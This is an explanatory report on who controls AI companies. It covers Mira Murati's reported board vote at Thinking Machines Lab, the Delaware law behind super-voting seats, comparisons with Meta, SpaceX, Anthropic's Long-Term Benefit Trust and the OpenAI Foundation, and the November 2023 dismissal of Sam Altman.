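# Mira Murati's super-voting board control at Thinking Machines Lab

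## What was reported about Murati's vote, and what is known about the company

Mira Murati, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly has a board vote equal to the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one. The Information, a subscription technology news outlet, reported this in spring 2025 based on documents that potential investors had received. This would let Murati decide alone any question that the board settles by majority. The company has declined to comment, and most of what other outlets have published about the arrangement is based on that story.

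A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions, such as whether to accept an offer to buy the company. Each board member, or director, ordinarily has one vote. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter (the founding document, which sets the voting rights of shares and directors), but they have no vote in board meetings. In a venture-backed startup, founders and investors usually hold most of the board seats, and investors tend to gain seats with each funding round. Press accounts describe Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the stockholders' interests. Murati's vote would therefore affect how the company weighs the two, as well as who runs it and who may buy it.

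### The reporting in spring and summer 2025

Stephanie Palazzolo and Natasha Mascarenhas, who wrote the original story, reported that Murati had told potential investors she was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation from a group led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The terms of that investment included the provisions on her board vote. The two reporters noted that founders of sought-after startups commonly hold special shares with more votes than most investors have, but judged that Murati might have unusual control even by that standard. The story probably appeared between Monday, April 28 and Friday, May 2, 2025, since Garfinkle (2025) called it "this week's news" in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, a column Fortune published that Friday.

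In a later newsletter for The Information, Palazzolo wrote that Murati essentially had "full veto power over the board" on matters such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving executive pay. "Veto" understates the terms reported in the first story, under which Murati had more votes than all the other directors together and so could also pass decisions they all opposed. Palazzolo added that unnamed lawyers considered this level of control unprecedented, but Greg Sands, the managing partner of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures, told her he had seen a similar setup within the previous month, when a defense AI startup was raising money.

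Garfinkle's column brought the story to a wider readership but added no independent confirmation. Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply. Garfinkle quoted four investors on the terms, but they spoke as outsiders. Sands had read about the deal, and Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures referred to the structure "that has been reported on." Their comments show how investors viewed such a vote but do not confirm that Murati has one. Because the two sides were still working on the deal, she wrote that it "would" give Murati the vote.

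The company had apparently raised the money by late June. *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg, 2025), published on June 23, cited people familiar with the matter who put the sum at close to $2 billion and the valuation at $10 billion before the investment. They asked for anonymity because the information was private. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and two other venture firms, Accel and Conviction Partners, joined it. The company again declined to comment. Bloomberg credited the Financial Times with earlier details of the funding, and *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B at $10B Valuation* (Bowden, 2025) also relied on the Financial Times.

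The Financial Times may be a second source for the vote. Data Phoenix's *Mira Murati's secretive startup Thinking Machines Lab raises $2B* credits both the Financial Times and The Information with the report that Murati's voting rights outweigh those of the other directors combined, but it doesn't say whether the Financial Times got this from its own sources or from The Information. If the Financial Times had its own sources, two newsrooms reported the claim independently, the second after investors had agreed to the deal.

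Other coverage dropped the attribution. Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* states as fact that Murati "holds board voting rights that outweigh all other directors combined." The many reports of this claim mostly rely on the same documents.

Those documents are good evidence of the terms on offer in the spring, but weaker evidence of what the investors signed, because the round was still open when the story appeared and the terms could still change. The company's charter, which it must file with the state where it incorporates, would settle the question because a provision giving one director extra votes belongs there. No outlet appears to have published the charter of Thinking Machines Lab. On the present evidence, the vote was a term of the deal about two months before the money came in. It probably remained one, but nobody has shown that it did.

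### The founders' shares

According to Garfinkle, The Information also reported a second unusual term, under which the founding team would hold super-voting shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares. Garfinkle does not mention what evidence The Information had for this, so it is harder to weigh than the report on the board vote. The founding team would vote these shares when stockholders elect directors or approve a merger, while Murati's extra votes count only inside the board.

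Garfinkle wrote that the founding team included many key AI researchers and advisers from OpenAI, where Murati had been chief technology officer. How this group divides its votes is not public, and there appears to be no report of how many shares Murati owns or whether her colleagues have given her their proxies, which would let her vote their shares. If her shares and any proxies give her a majority of the stockholders' votes, she can choose the directors as well as outvote them. Otherwise, her control of the company depends partly on other stockholders, who might come to disagree with her.

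Three of the six co-founders had left by January 2026, according to Veeravalli's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile that Contrary Research updated that month. Super-voting shares often convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them or leaves the company. It is not known whether Thinking Machines Lab set up its shares this way, or what happened to the departed founders' votes.

### The company and its legal form

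Murati left OpenAI in September 2024. Ten months earlier she had briefly been its interim chief executive, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Veeravalli writes that she began raising money less than a month after leaving, and that people close to her saw no clear product vision then. By January 2025 she had recruited five co-founders who had all worked at OpenAI: John Schulman (also an OpenAI co-founder), Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz.

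Thinking Machines Lab launched publicly on February 18, 2025. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) contrasts it with other startups founded by former OpenAI executives, such as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which had committed more single-mindedly to AI more powerful than humans. Murati said she aimed to build systems that work with people, instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. About 30 researchers had joined by the launch, some 20 of them from OpenAI. Veeravalli dates the company's founding to February 2025, but Garfinkle called it seven months old at the start of May, which points to about October 2024.

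eWeek reported at the launch that Murati had structured the company as a public benefit corporation. Its mission, in eWeek's summary, was to help people adapt AI systems to their own needs, to lay the foundation for more capable systems and to foster open science. This is a press account of the legal form, and the charter would be needed to confirm it. The charter of a public benefit corporation also contains the exact wording of the public benefit, which can differ from the mission that a company announces to the press. For Thinking Machines Lab that wording matters more than usual, because one director could determine how much weight the board gives it.

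The company released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune open AI models, which means training them further on their own data. In June 2026 Murati previewed a second line of work, "interaction models," which take in continuous audio, video and text so that a user can interrupt them or change course mid-sentence. The company puts the response time of one such model at 0.40 seconds, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* (2026).

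### Later funding, and whether the vote survived

Press reports give two valuations from the 2025 round, and both are right. Investors valued the company at $10 billion before they put in their $2 billion and at about $12 billion afterwards. Kahn and Goldman (2026) use the second figure in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Veeravalli dates the round to June and also lists the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco as investors. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, which relays reporting from The Information, dates the round to July.

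Later funding rounds could affect Murati's vote because new investors negotiate new terms. Garfinkle wrote that founders have to keep earning such provisions, because investors in later rounds will ask for more traditional governance if the company's performance is mediocre.

Within months, in late 2025, Murati sought up to $5 billion more at a valuation that one source put at $50 billion or more, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which again relies on The Information. The company was still pursuing that round in January 2026, when Zoph, Metz and several others left and, The Decoder reported, investors grew uneasy. The talks later broke off. In March 2026, the company announced that Nvidia had invested in it and that the two had formed a partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems, partly to train advanced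 models. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called the investment "significant" but gave no amount.

New fundraising talks became public on September 3, 2026. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a raise of $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. The outlet soon updated the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia and Accel in talks to lead. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that most other coverage kept the smaller number. The company had not announced anything. The reporter, Amir Efrati, said the detail came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. As a large investor in the company, Andreessen Horowitz is well placed to know about them, but it also gains from a high valuation.

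On November 9, Business Insider's unnamed sources thought the round could close soon. Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language article that relays Business Insider, puts the round at $5 billion, led by Accel, at a valuation of $40 billion before the investment, or about $45 billion after it. By early December 2026 there was no report that the round had closed.

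No report has come to light on whether the investors in these negotiations kept Murati's super-vote, changed it or let it lapse. The press also does not appear to have named the other directors or said how many there are, so it is unclear how many votes hers has to outweigh. The circumstantial evidence is mixed. Accel and Nvidia both invested in 2025 and already accepted whatever terms that round ended on, and the $40 billion price, four times the 2025 valuation, suggests that Murati can still bargain. But that price is less than she sought a year earlier, half of the original founders have left, and she is now asking for more than twice as much money as in the first round.

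In June 2026, Murati gave Emily Chang of Bloomberg her first major interview in about 18 months. She argued that too few people make the consequential decisions in AI, and said the lack of structural checks worries her more than the character of any one leader. The Next Web's account of the interview does not mention her own board vote.

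## How a super-voting board seat works, and how it differs from super-voting shares

A super-voting board seat gives a director more than one vote in board decisions. Murati reportedly has as many votes as all the other directors combined, plus one, which gives her a majority on a board of any size. With four other directors who have one vote each, she would have five of the nine votes and would win 5 to 4 even if all of them opposed her.

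Adding directors does not end this majority. If investors in a later round receive two more seats, the other directors have six votes and Murati has seven. Her share of the votes falls from 56% to 54%, and it would keep falling as the board grew but always stay above half. A fixed number of votes would be less secure, because a founder with five votes would outvote four other directors but tie with five and lose to six.

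The "plus one" gives Murati full control rather than only a veto. If she had only as many votes as the other four directors combined, she could block any proposal, because a motion needs a majority and a 4–4 tie defeats it, but she could not pass one without another director's vote. The Information's word "veto" fits that position. A fifth vote lets her also pass motions on her own, such as one to accept an offer for the company.

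### The legal basis

State law determines whether a super-voting board seat is valid and how it works, but no public source appears to confirm where Thinking Machines Lab is incorporated. A trademark record, Gleanmark's *THINKING MACHINES LAB Trademark*, lists the owner as Thinking Machines Lab Inc. but gives no state. Delaware is the most likely state. According to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, two-thirds of publicly traded US companies are Delaware corporations, and a study by Robert Daines found that private companies choose either Delaware or their home state. Thinking Machines Lab is based in San Francisco, so the main alternative is California. The rest of this account assumes Delaware law applies.

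Section 141(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others. The provision has to be in the charter, so a private agreement between Murati and her investors would not be enough. The law firm Mintz writes that venture lawyers usually think of the section as the rule on whether a director may have more or less than one vote.

Under the same section, wherever Delaware's corporation law refers to a majority of the directors, it means a majority of their votes. This affects the quorum, the minimum attendance a board needs to act, which is normally a majority. With five of nine votes, Murati would apparently be a quorum by herself, and the other four directors could not form one without her. She could stop the board from acting by staying away. Garfinkle pointed out that she can choose not to vote, but under the default rules, attending and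 abstaining would block a motion instead of leaving it to her colleagues. A motion needs a majority of the votes present, and they have only four of nine. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as one-third, which would let the others meet and decide without her.

Murati still needs a meeting to outvote the other directors, because a board can act in writing without one only if every director consents. The other directors would therefore have a chance to object before the vote.

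The extra votes also apply in any board committee she joins, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Her majority on the full board lets her create committees and choose their members. Investors who wanted an audit committee outside her control would have to write that into the company's documents. They could also have asked for a higher voting threshold on certain decisions. If selling a division required 60% of the board's votes, her five of nine would not be enough. No report mentions such a threshold at Thinking Machines Lab, but confirming that there is none would require reading the charter and bylaws.

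### The limits on a controlling director

In Delaware, most mergers, most charter amendments, and a sale of substantially all the company's assets need approval from the stockholders as well as the board. The board generally has to approve them first, so stockholders can reject a merger that Murati wants but cannot force through one that she opposes. Her extra votes are in the charter, so stockholders cannot remove them without a board resolution, which she can block.

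Stockholders can also remove Murati from the board. By default, the holders of a majority of the shares that vote in director elections can remove any director, with or without cause, and the Delaware Code provides for an annual meeting to elect directors. Removal by stockholders is the most serious threat to a founder with a super-voting seat but few shares. Murati would win any board vote on replacing her as chief executive, so her opponents would first have to remove her as a director.

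The charter can make removing a director much harder. If one class of shares has the right to elect a particular director, only that class can remove the director without cause. So if the founders' shares alone elect Murati's seat, other investors cannot vote her out without cause. If directors serve staggered terms of two or three years, stockholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If the extra votes belong to the seat rather than to Murati by name, her successor would inherit them. Which of these terms apply depends on the charter, which is unpublished.

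Her board vote does not let her remove other directors, because that power belongs to stockholders. A director the investors chose would lose every vote against her but would still attend meetings and see the company's records.

Startup investors usually negotiate protective provisions, which let them block certain actions even if the board approves them. These actions typically include selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs and changing the charter in ways that hurt them. Broad provisions would offset much of the control that the super-vote gives Murati. Andreessen Horowitz probably has some of these rights, but neither side has disclosed them.

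Murati owes the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, regardless of what the documents contain or how many votes she has. But somebody has to sue to enforce those duties, and Delaware courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by a director who had no personal stake in it. The duties therefore protect better against self-dealing than against bad judgment.

Delaware rewrote its rules on self-dealing in 2025. Suppose Thinking Machines Lab wanted to buy a business that Murati owned. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, the purchase would be safe from a lawsuit over her conflict of interest if it met any one of three conditions:

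- Directors with no stake in the purchase approved it by a majority, in good faith and knowing the facts.
- Stockholders with no stake in it approved it by a majority of the votes cast, also knowing the facts.
- The purchase was fair to the company and its stockholders.

Murati's own votes would not count toward either approval. When a majority of the directors have a stake in a deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve it. Under section 141(d), this seems to apply even if Murati is the only director with a stake, because she alone holds a majority of the board's votes. She could use that majority to pick the committee, but a court could still examine whether its members were disinterested.

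Stricter rules may apply if Murati is a "controlling stockholder." A controlling stockholder can safely cash out all the other stockholders only if both a disinterested committee and the disinterested stockholders approve, or if the deal is shown to be fair. The definition covers anyone who controls the election of directors holding a majority of the board's votes. Murati's seat alone holds that majority, so she is a controlling stockholder if she controls the election to it. Having the extra board votes is not enough by itself. She might also qualify with a third of the stockholders' votes, given her power as chief executive. The charter and the list of stockholders would show whether she qualifies, but neither is public.

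None of these conflict rules would affect a decision in which she has no personal interest, such as when to release an AI model. If the company is a public benefit corporation, as reported, its directors must weigh its stated benefit in such decisions, but enforcement is weak. In Delaware, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a private company's shares can sue over this duty. At the company's 2025 valuation of about $12 billion, 2% is worth roughly $240 million. Members of the public whom the company is meant to benefit cannot sue over it. A director also meets the duty by making any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

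### What super-voting shares do

Holders of super-voting shares control the board indirectly, by electing and removing directors. Their extra votes also depend on the charter, because under Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019), each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise.

If a company has 100 shares, and the founder's single share carries 100 votes while the other 99 carry one vote each, the founder owns 1% of the stock but holds a majority of the votes (100 of 199). If the founder's shares carried ten votes each, the founder would need just over 9% of the stock for a majority.

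The reported 100-vote shares at Thinking Machines Lab belong to the founding team, so they do not necessarily give Murati control. The real split is not public, but suppose there were six founders who each owned 5% of the company in such shares, and investors owned the other 70% in ordinary ones. Together the founders would have 98% of the votes, but each would have only 16%. Murati would need the support of three of the other five to be sure of keeping her seat.

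The board seat, by contrast, is Murati's alone. It would let her win every ordinary board vote without her co-founders' agreement, but stockholders could still remove her or reject her mergers if she lacked a majority among them.

A founder with most of the stockholders' votes but only one board vote can replace directors who defy her. Until she does, they can dismiss her as chief executive or reject a deal she wants. She may also be unable to replace all of them, because venture investors often have the right to elect their own directors, and only those investors can vote to remove them without cause. If investors filled most of the seats this way, even a founder with 90% of the stockholders' votes would not control the board.

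Someone who has both a super-voting board seat and super-voting shares can keep the seat through her shares and outvote the investors' directors on the board. She can also approve a merger in both the board vote and the shareholder vote. Others could still stop her through protective provisions, any separate vote that the charter gives to a class of shares, or a lawsuit.

### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

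Garfinkle wrote that the reported vote would give Murati more control than even founders such as Mark Zuckerberg have through their shares. That is right about board meetings, where Zuckerberg has one vote out of twelve. It can't be confirmed for stockholder votes, because Murati's control over them, unlike Zuckerberg's, is not on the public record.

Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes at Meta on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owns almost all of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each and make up about 13% of the company's stock. Stockholders elect the whole board every year, so Zuckerberg can re-elect himself and replace anyone else. The other directors could in principle dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. His majority also lets him decide mergers and any sale of the company, according to a Meta risk disclosure reproduced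 by TipRanks.

Other stockholders can protest this but not change it. The ballot for Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 included a proposal on the two-class share structure and another asking the company to publish voting results for each class. The board opposed both. Barchart (2026) reported that stockholders voted down the outside proposals, which Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat. But his control depends on keeping his shares. If the Class B shares fell below half of the total votes, he would lose his majority, and Meta's directors would move to staggered three-year terms.

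Elon Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger. SpaceX acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and sold shares to the public in June. It is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules do not apply. A later version of the prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.3% if the underwriting banks bought all the extra shares available to them, and SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had. Musk owned about 46% of the stock, including a billion ten-vote shares that he will fully earn only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. He can already vote those shares, which carry more than 15% of all the votes.

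Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, in a separate vote. That meant five of the eight directors described in the prospectus. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) reports that the board added a ninth director, the venture investor Roelof Botha, days after the offering, but 51% of nine still rounds up to five. CII (2026), an association of large investors, objected that this right does not depend on the ten-to-one votes and lasts as long as any Class B share exists. Musk could therefore sell enough stock to lose his majority of the overall vote and still choose most of the board, if he kept most of the remaining Class B shares.

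Only SpaceX's Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he owns about 92% of their shares. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), pension fund officials complained that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. Under the reported terms, the board of Thinking Machines Lab has that power, but Murati would cast the deciding votes.

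Both founders could keep control when their companies listed on a stock exchange. Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling stockholder from several of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. Meta qualifies for these exemptions but still has a mostly independent board. SpaceX uses some of them, and its committee on pay and nominations includes Antonio Gracias, whom the company does not count as independent.

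Because they are listed, Meta and SpaceX have to publish who sits on their boards, how many votes the founder has, and what business the company does with its own directors. Meta, for example, reported paying about $2.3 billion in 2025 to the chipmaker Broadcom, whose chief executive was then a Meta director. SpaceX also had to file its charter with its prospectus. Thinking Machines Lab is private and does not have to publish any of this. If it is a Delaware corporation, though, anyone can order a copy of its charter from the state for a fee, and the charter should show whether Murati has extra votes and who elects her seat.

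## Boards designed to protect a mission at Anthropic and OpenAI

Murati's reported vote lets the chief executive decide any matter before the board. Anthropic and OpenAI, both much larger AI companies, have tried nearly the opposite by letting a separate body that is meant to put the company's mission first choose most or all of the directors. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Both structures are meant to prevent founders or investors from having final control when the mission and profit conflict.

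Both companies are also public benefit corporations, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That status gives directors more freedom to refuse a profitable deal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Gadinis thought the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it. A public benefit corporation's board could have considered more than the price. But the status does not affect who sits on the board, and the Trust and the Foundation exist to control that.

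### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic amended its charter in 2023 to create a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds. The Trust has five seats for trustees. In October 2026 four people filled them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
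- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

Trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and stockholders have no vote in the choice.

The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, now a single share. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on other stockholder matters. The Trust could not elect a majority at first, but the number of directors it could elect rose in stages.

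The board had seven seats in early October 2026, four of them for the Trust to fill, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The Trust's directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The four directors the Trust had elected served together only from Narasimhan's appointment in April until then.

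With that seat empty, the Trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, one short of a majority. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. This gave Dario Amodei a weak form of Murati's reported power, because it mattered only in a tie and the trustees could make ties unlikely by filling the empty seat.

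Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion in total. Trading was due to begin the next day. The prospectus set out five classes of stock for the listed company:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
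| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the directors the Trust does not choose |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry economic rights. The founders' 50.1% gives them control through shares, but the seven exercise it jointly. If most of them cannot agree, their 50.1% is voted in the same proportions as the Class A stock. Their control lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

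So Anthropic has divided control between its founders and the Trust. The Trust's directors could stop most mergers in the board vote and the founders could stop them in the stockholder vote, so neither group could sell the company alone. If the Trust filled all its seats, its directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board because their votes elect the remaining directors. Under Murati's reported terms, no group of directors could dismiss her as chief executive.

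*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company, and Anthropic has to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they object, they have to act through the directors they elect. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in late October, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. Daniela Amodei was to sit on the nominating committee even though she is an executive. The Trust's control of most board seats gives Anthropic the same Nasdaq exemptions as Meta and SpaceX.

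In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders largely to run Anthropic while their special share lasts, and the Trust to run it afterwards. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view, since none of the four became known for AI safety research. That may matter less when the trustees choose directors than when they judge whether those directors have assessed a dangerous model correctly. In the Fortune article *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

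### Whether stockholders can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who had worked on the Trust, presented the stockholders' power to make such changes as a safeguard.

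Critics saw a possible loophole, and one published a post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The Trust's power depends largely on the size of the supermajority needed to overrule it, which Anthropic did not publish. If it takes 90% of the votes, a few dissenting stockholders can protect the Trust. If it takes two-thirds, the founders and a handful of large investors might be able to overrule it together. Trustees who knew that could avoid any decision likely to provoke such a vote, which would make the Trust weak even if nobody ever overruled it.

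The Anthropic charter in force in early October 2026 allowed the Trust's stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent, and loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the Trust. Any override mechanism therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the Trust can appoint. On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed.

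Anthropic has answered that the Trust is an experiment, and that somebody would need a way to correct it if the design turned out to be flawed or the trustees used their power badly. The threshold for an override rises because the company expects to need fewer corrections as it gains experience, while the stakes grow. The possible need for correction is a good reason to have some override, since the trustees choose their own successors and no one else could replace them. But Anthropic's argument doesn't address the criticism of the threshold, which outsiders could judge only by seeing the number.

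The listing seems to have changed who can use the override. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, public investors cannot do so on their own, which protects the Trust from stockholders who want faster profits. But it leaves the Trust exposed to the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. Many of them also own stock, so unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company.

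### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that the nonprofit's board controlled. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI instead turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

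The Foundation received the right to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and to remove them at any time, while the Trust at Anthropic has the right to choose only a majority. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company's stock, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, so it can keep that right as new share sales dilute its holding.

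The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. If the Foundation's directors delayed a profitable model, they could reduce the value of the stock that pays for its charitable work. That gives them a reason to consider the share price, though they might still decide correctly.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed, on several conditions, not to oppose the reorganization. The company's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, a stricter rule than the balancing the law requires of other public benefit corporations. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require the company to take precautions and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also has to give the attorneys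 general advance notice of significant governance changes. The conditions give public officials a role in holding the company to its mission, which ordinary public benefit corporations leave to their stockholders.

Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, doubted that the Foundation would be independent enough to use these powers. At the time of the reorganization, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Foundation directors who voted to remove a company director would therefore usually have been removing themselves or a close colleague. Altman sat on both boards, so he had a say in choosing the directors who could dismiss him.

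Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has maintained that the nonprofit remains in control. The attorneys general also dealt with part of the objection. They barred the chair of the safety committee from the company's board but gave him the right to attend its meetings and see its papers. They also gave the Foundation a year, until late October 2026, to have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Overlap between the boards has some merit, since directors who see the company's work closely can better tell when to intervene. But two outsiders could only raise an alarm, not outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, so the decision to remove company directors would still lie mostly with people who are company directors themselves.

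### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI had already tested this kind of board in November 2023, two years before the reorganization. At the time, the nonprofit's six-member board controlled the whole company, and no investor had a seat on it, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Murati, then the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

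Murati had contributed to the case against Altman. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and he later testified that most or all of the screenshots in it had come from Murati. He gave this testimony in an October 2025 deposition for a lawsuit by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who alleged that the company and its leaders had abandoned its nonprofit mission.

Over the weekend Murati began working to bring Altman back. The board replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three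 days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

The 2026 trial in Musk's lawsuit produced two views of Murati's part in this, both discussed in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), a transcript of her June interview with Emily Chang. Murati had testified that she feared OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart. In Chang's paraphrase, Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that she was the wind. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission, because the case ended on what Chang called a technicality.

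In the interview, Murati stood by the feedback she had given the board. She said she accepted the interim post when the directors asked her to, and acted quickly once she saw that their decision could destroy the company. If she hadn't, she said, "quite likely OpenAI would have imploded." Her one regret was not looking harder at the directors' plan for the transition, because they turned out not to have one.

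Murati and Toner disagree about Murati's motives, but in both accounts her support was decisive. Murati has an obvious interest in presenting her change of course as a rescue, and Toner lost her board seat because of how the week ended. The staff letter is better evidence that the danger was real, because most of the company threatened to leave and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The letter does not prove that they would all have left, or that they were thinking only of the mission. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money.

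The board might have done better with more preparation. The directors gave employees little explanation, told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement, and appointed Murati interim chief executive although she had not committed herself to their decision. If they had secured her support and prepared a case they could make in public, fewer people might have signed the letter. Even then, they would have had to win over people who had no vote on the board.

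Anthropic's Trust has not faced such a test. A commenter on the post about whether the Trust is powerless worried more about governance that looks effective on paper but fails in practice than about governance that is ineffective by design. Even if the Trust's legal powers are as strong as Anthropic suggests, directors who dismissed Dario Amodei would need enough of the other co-founders and employees to stay, as well as the cooperation of Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

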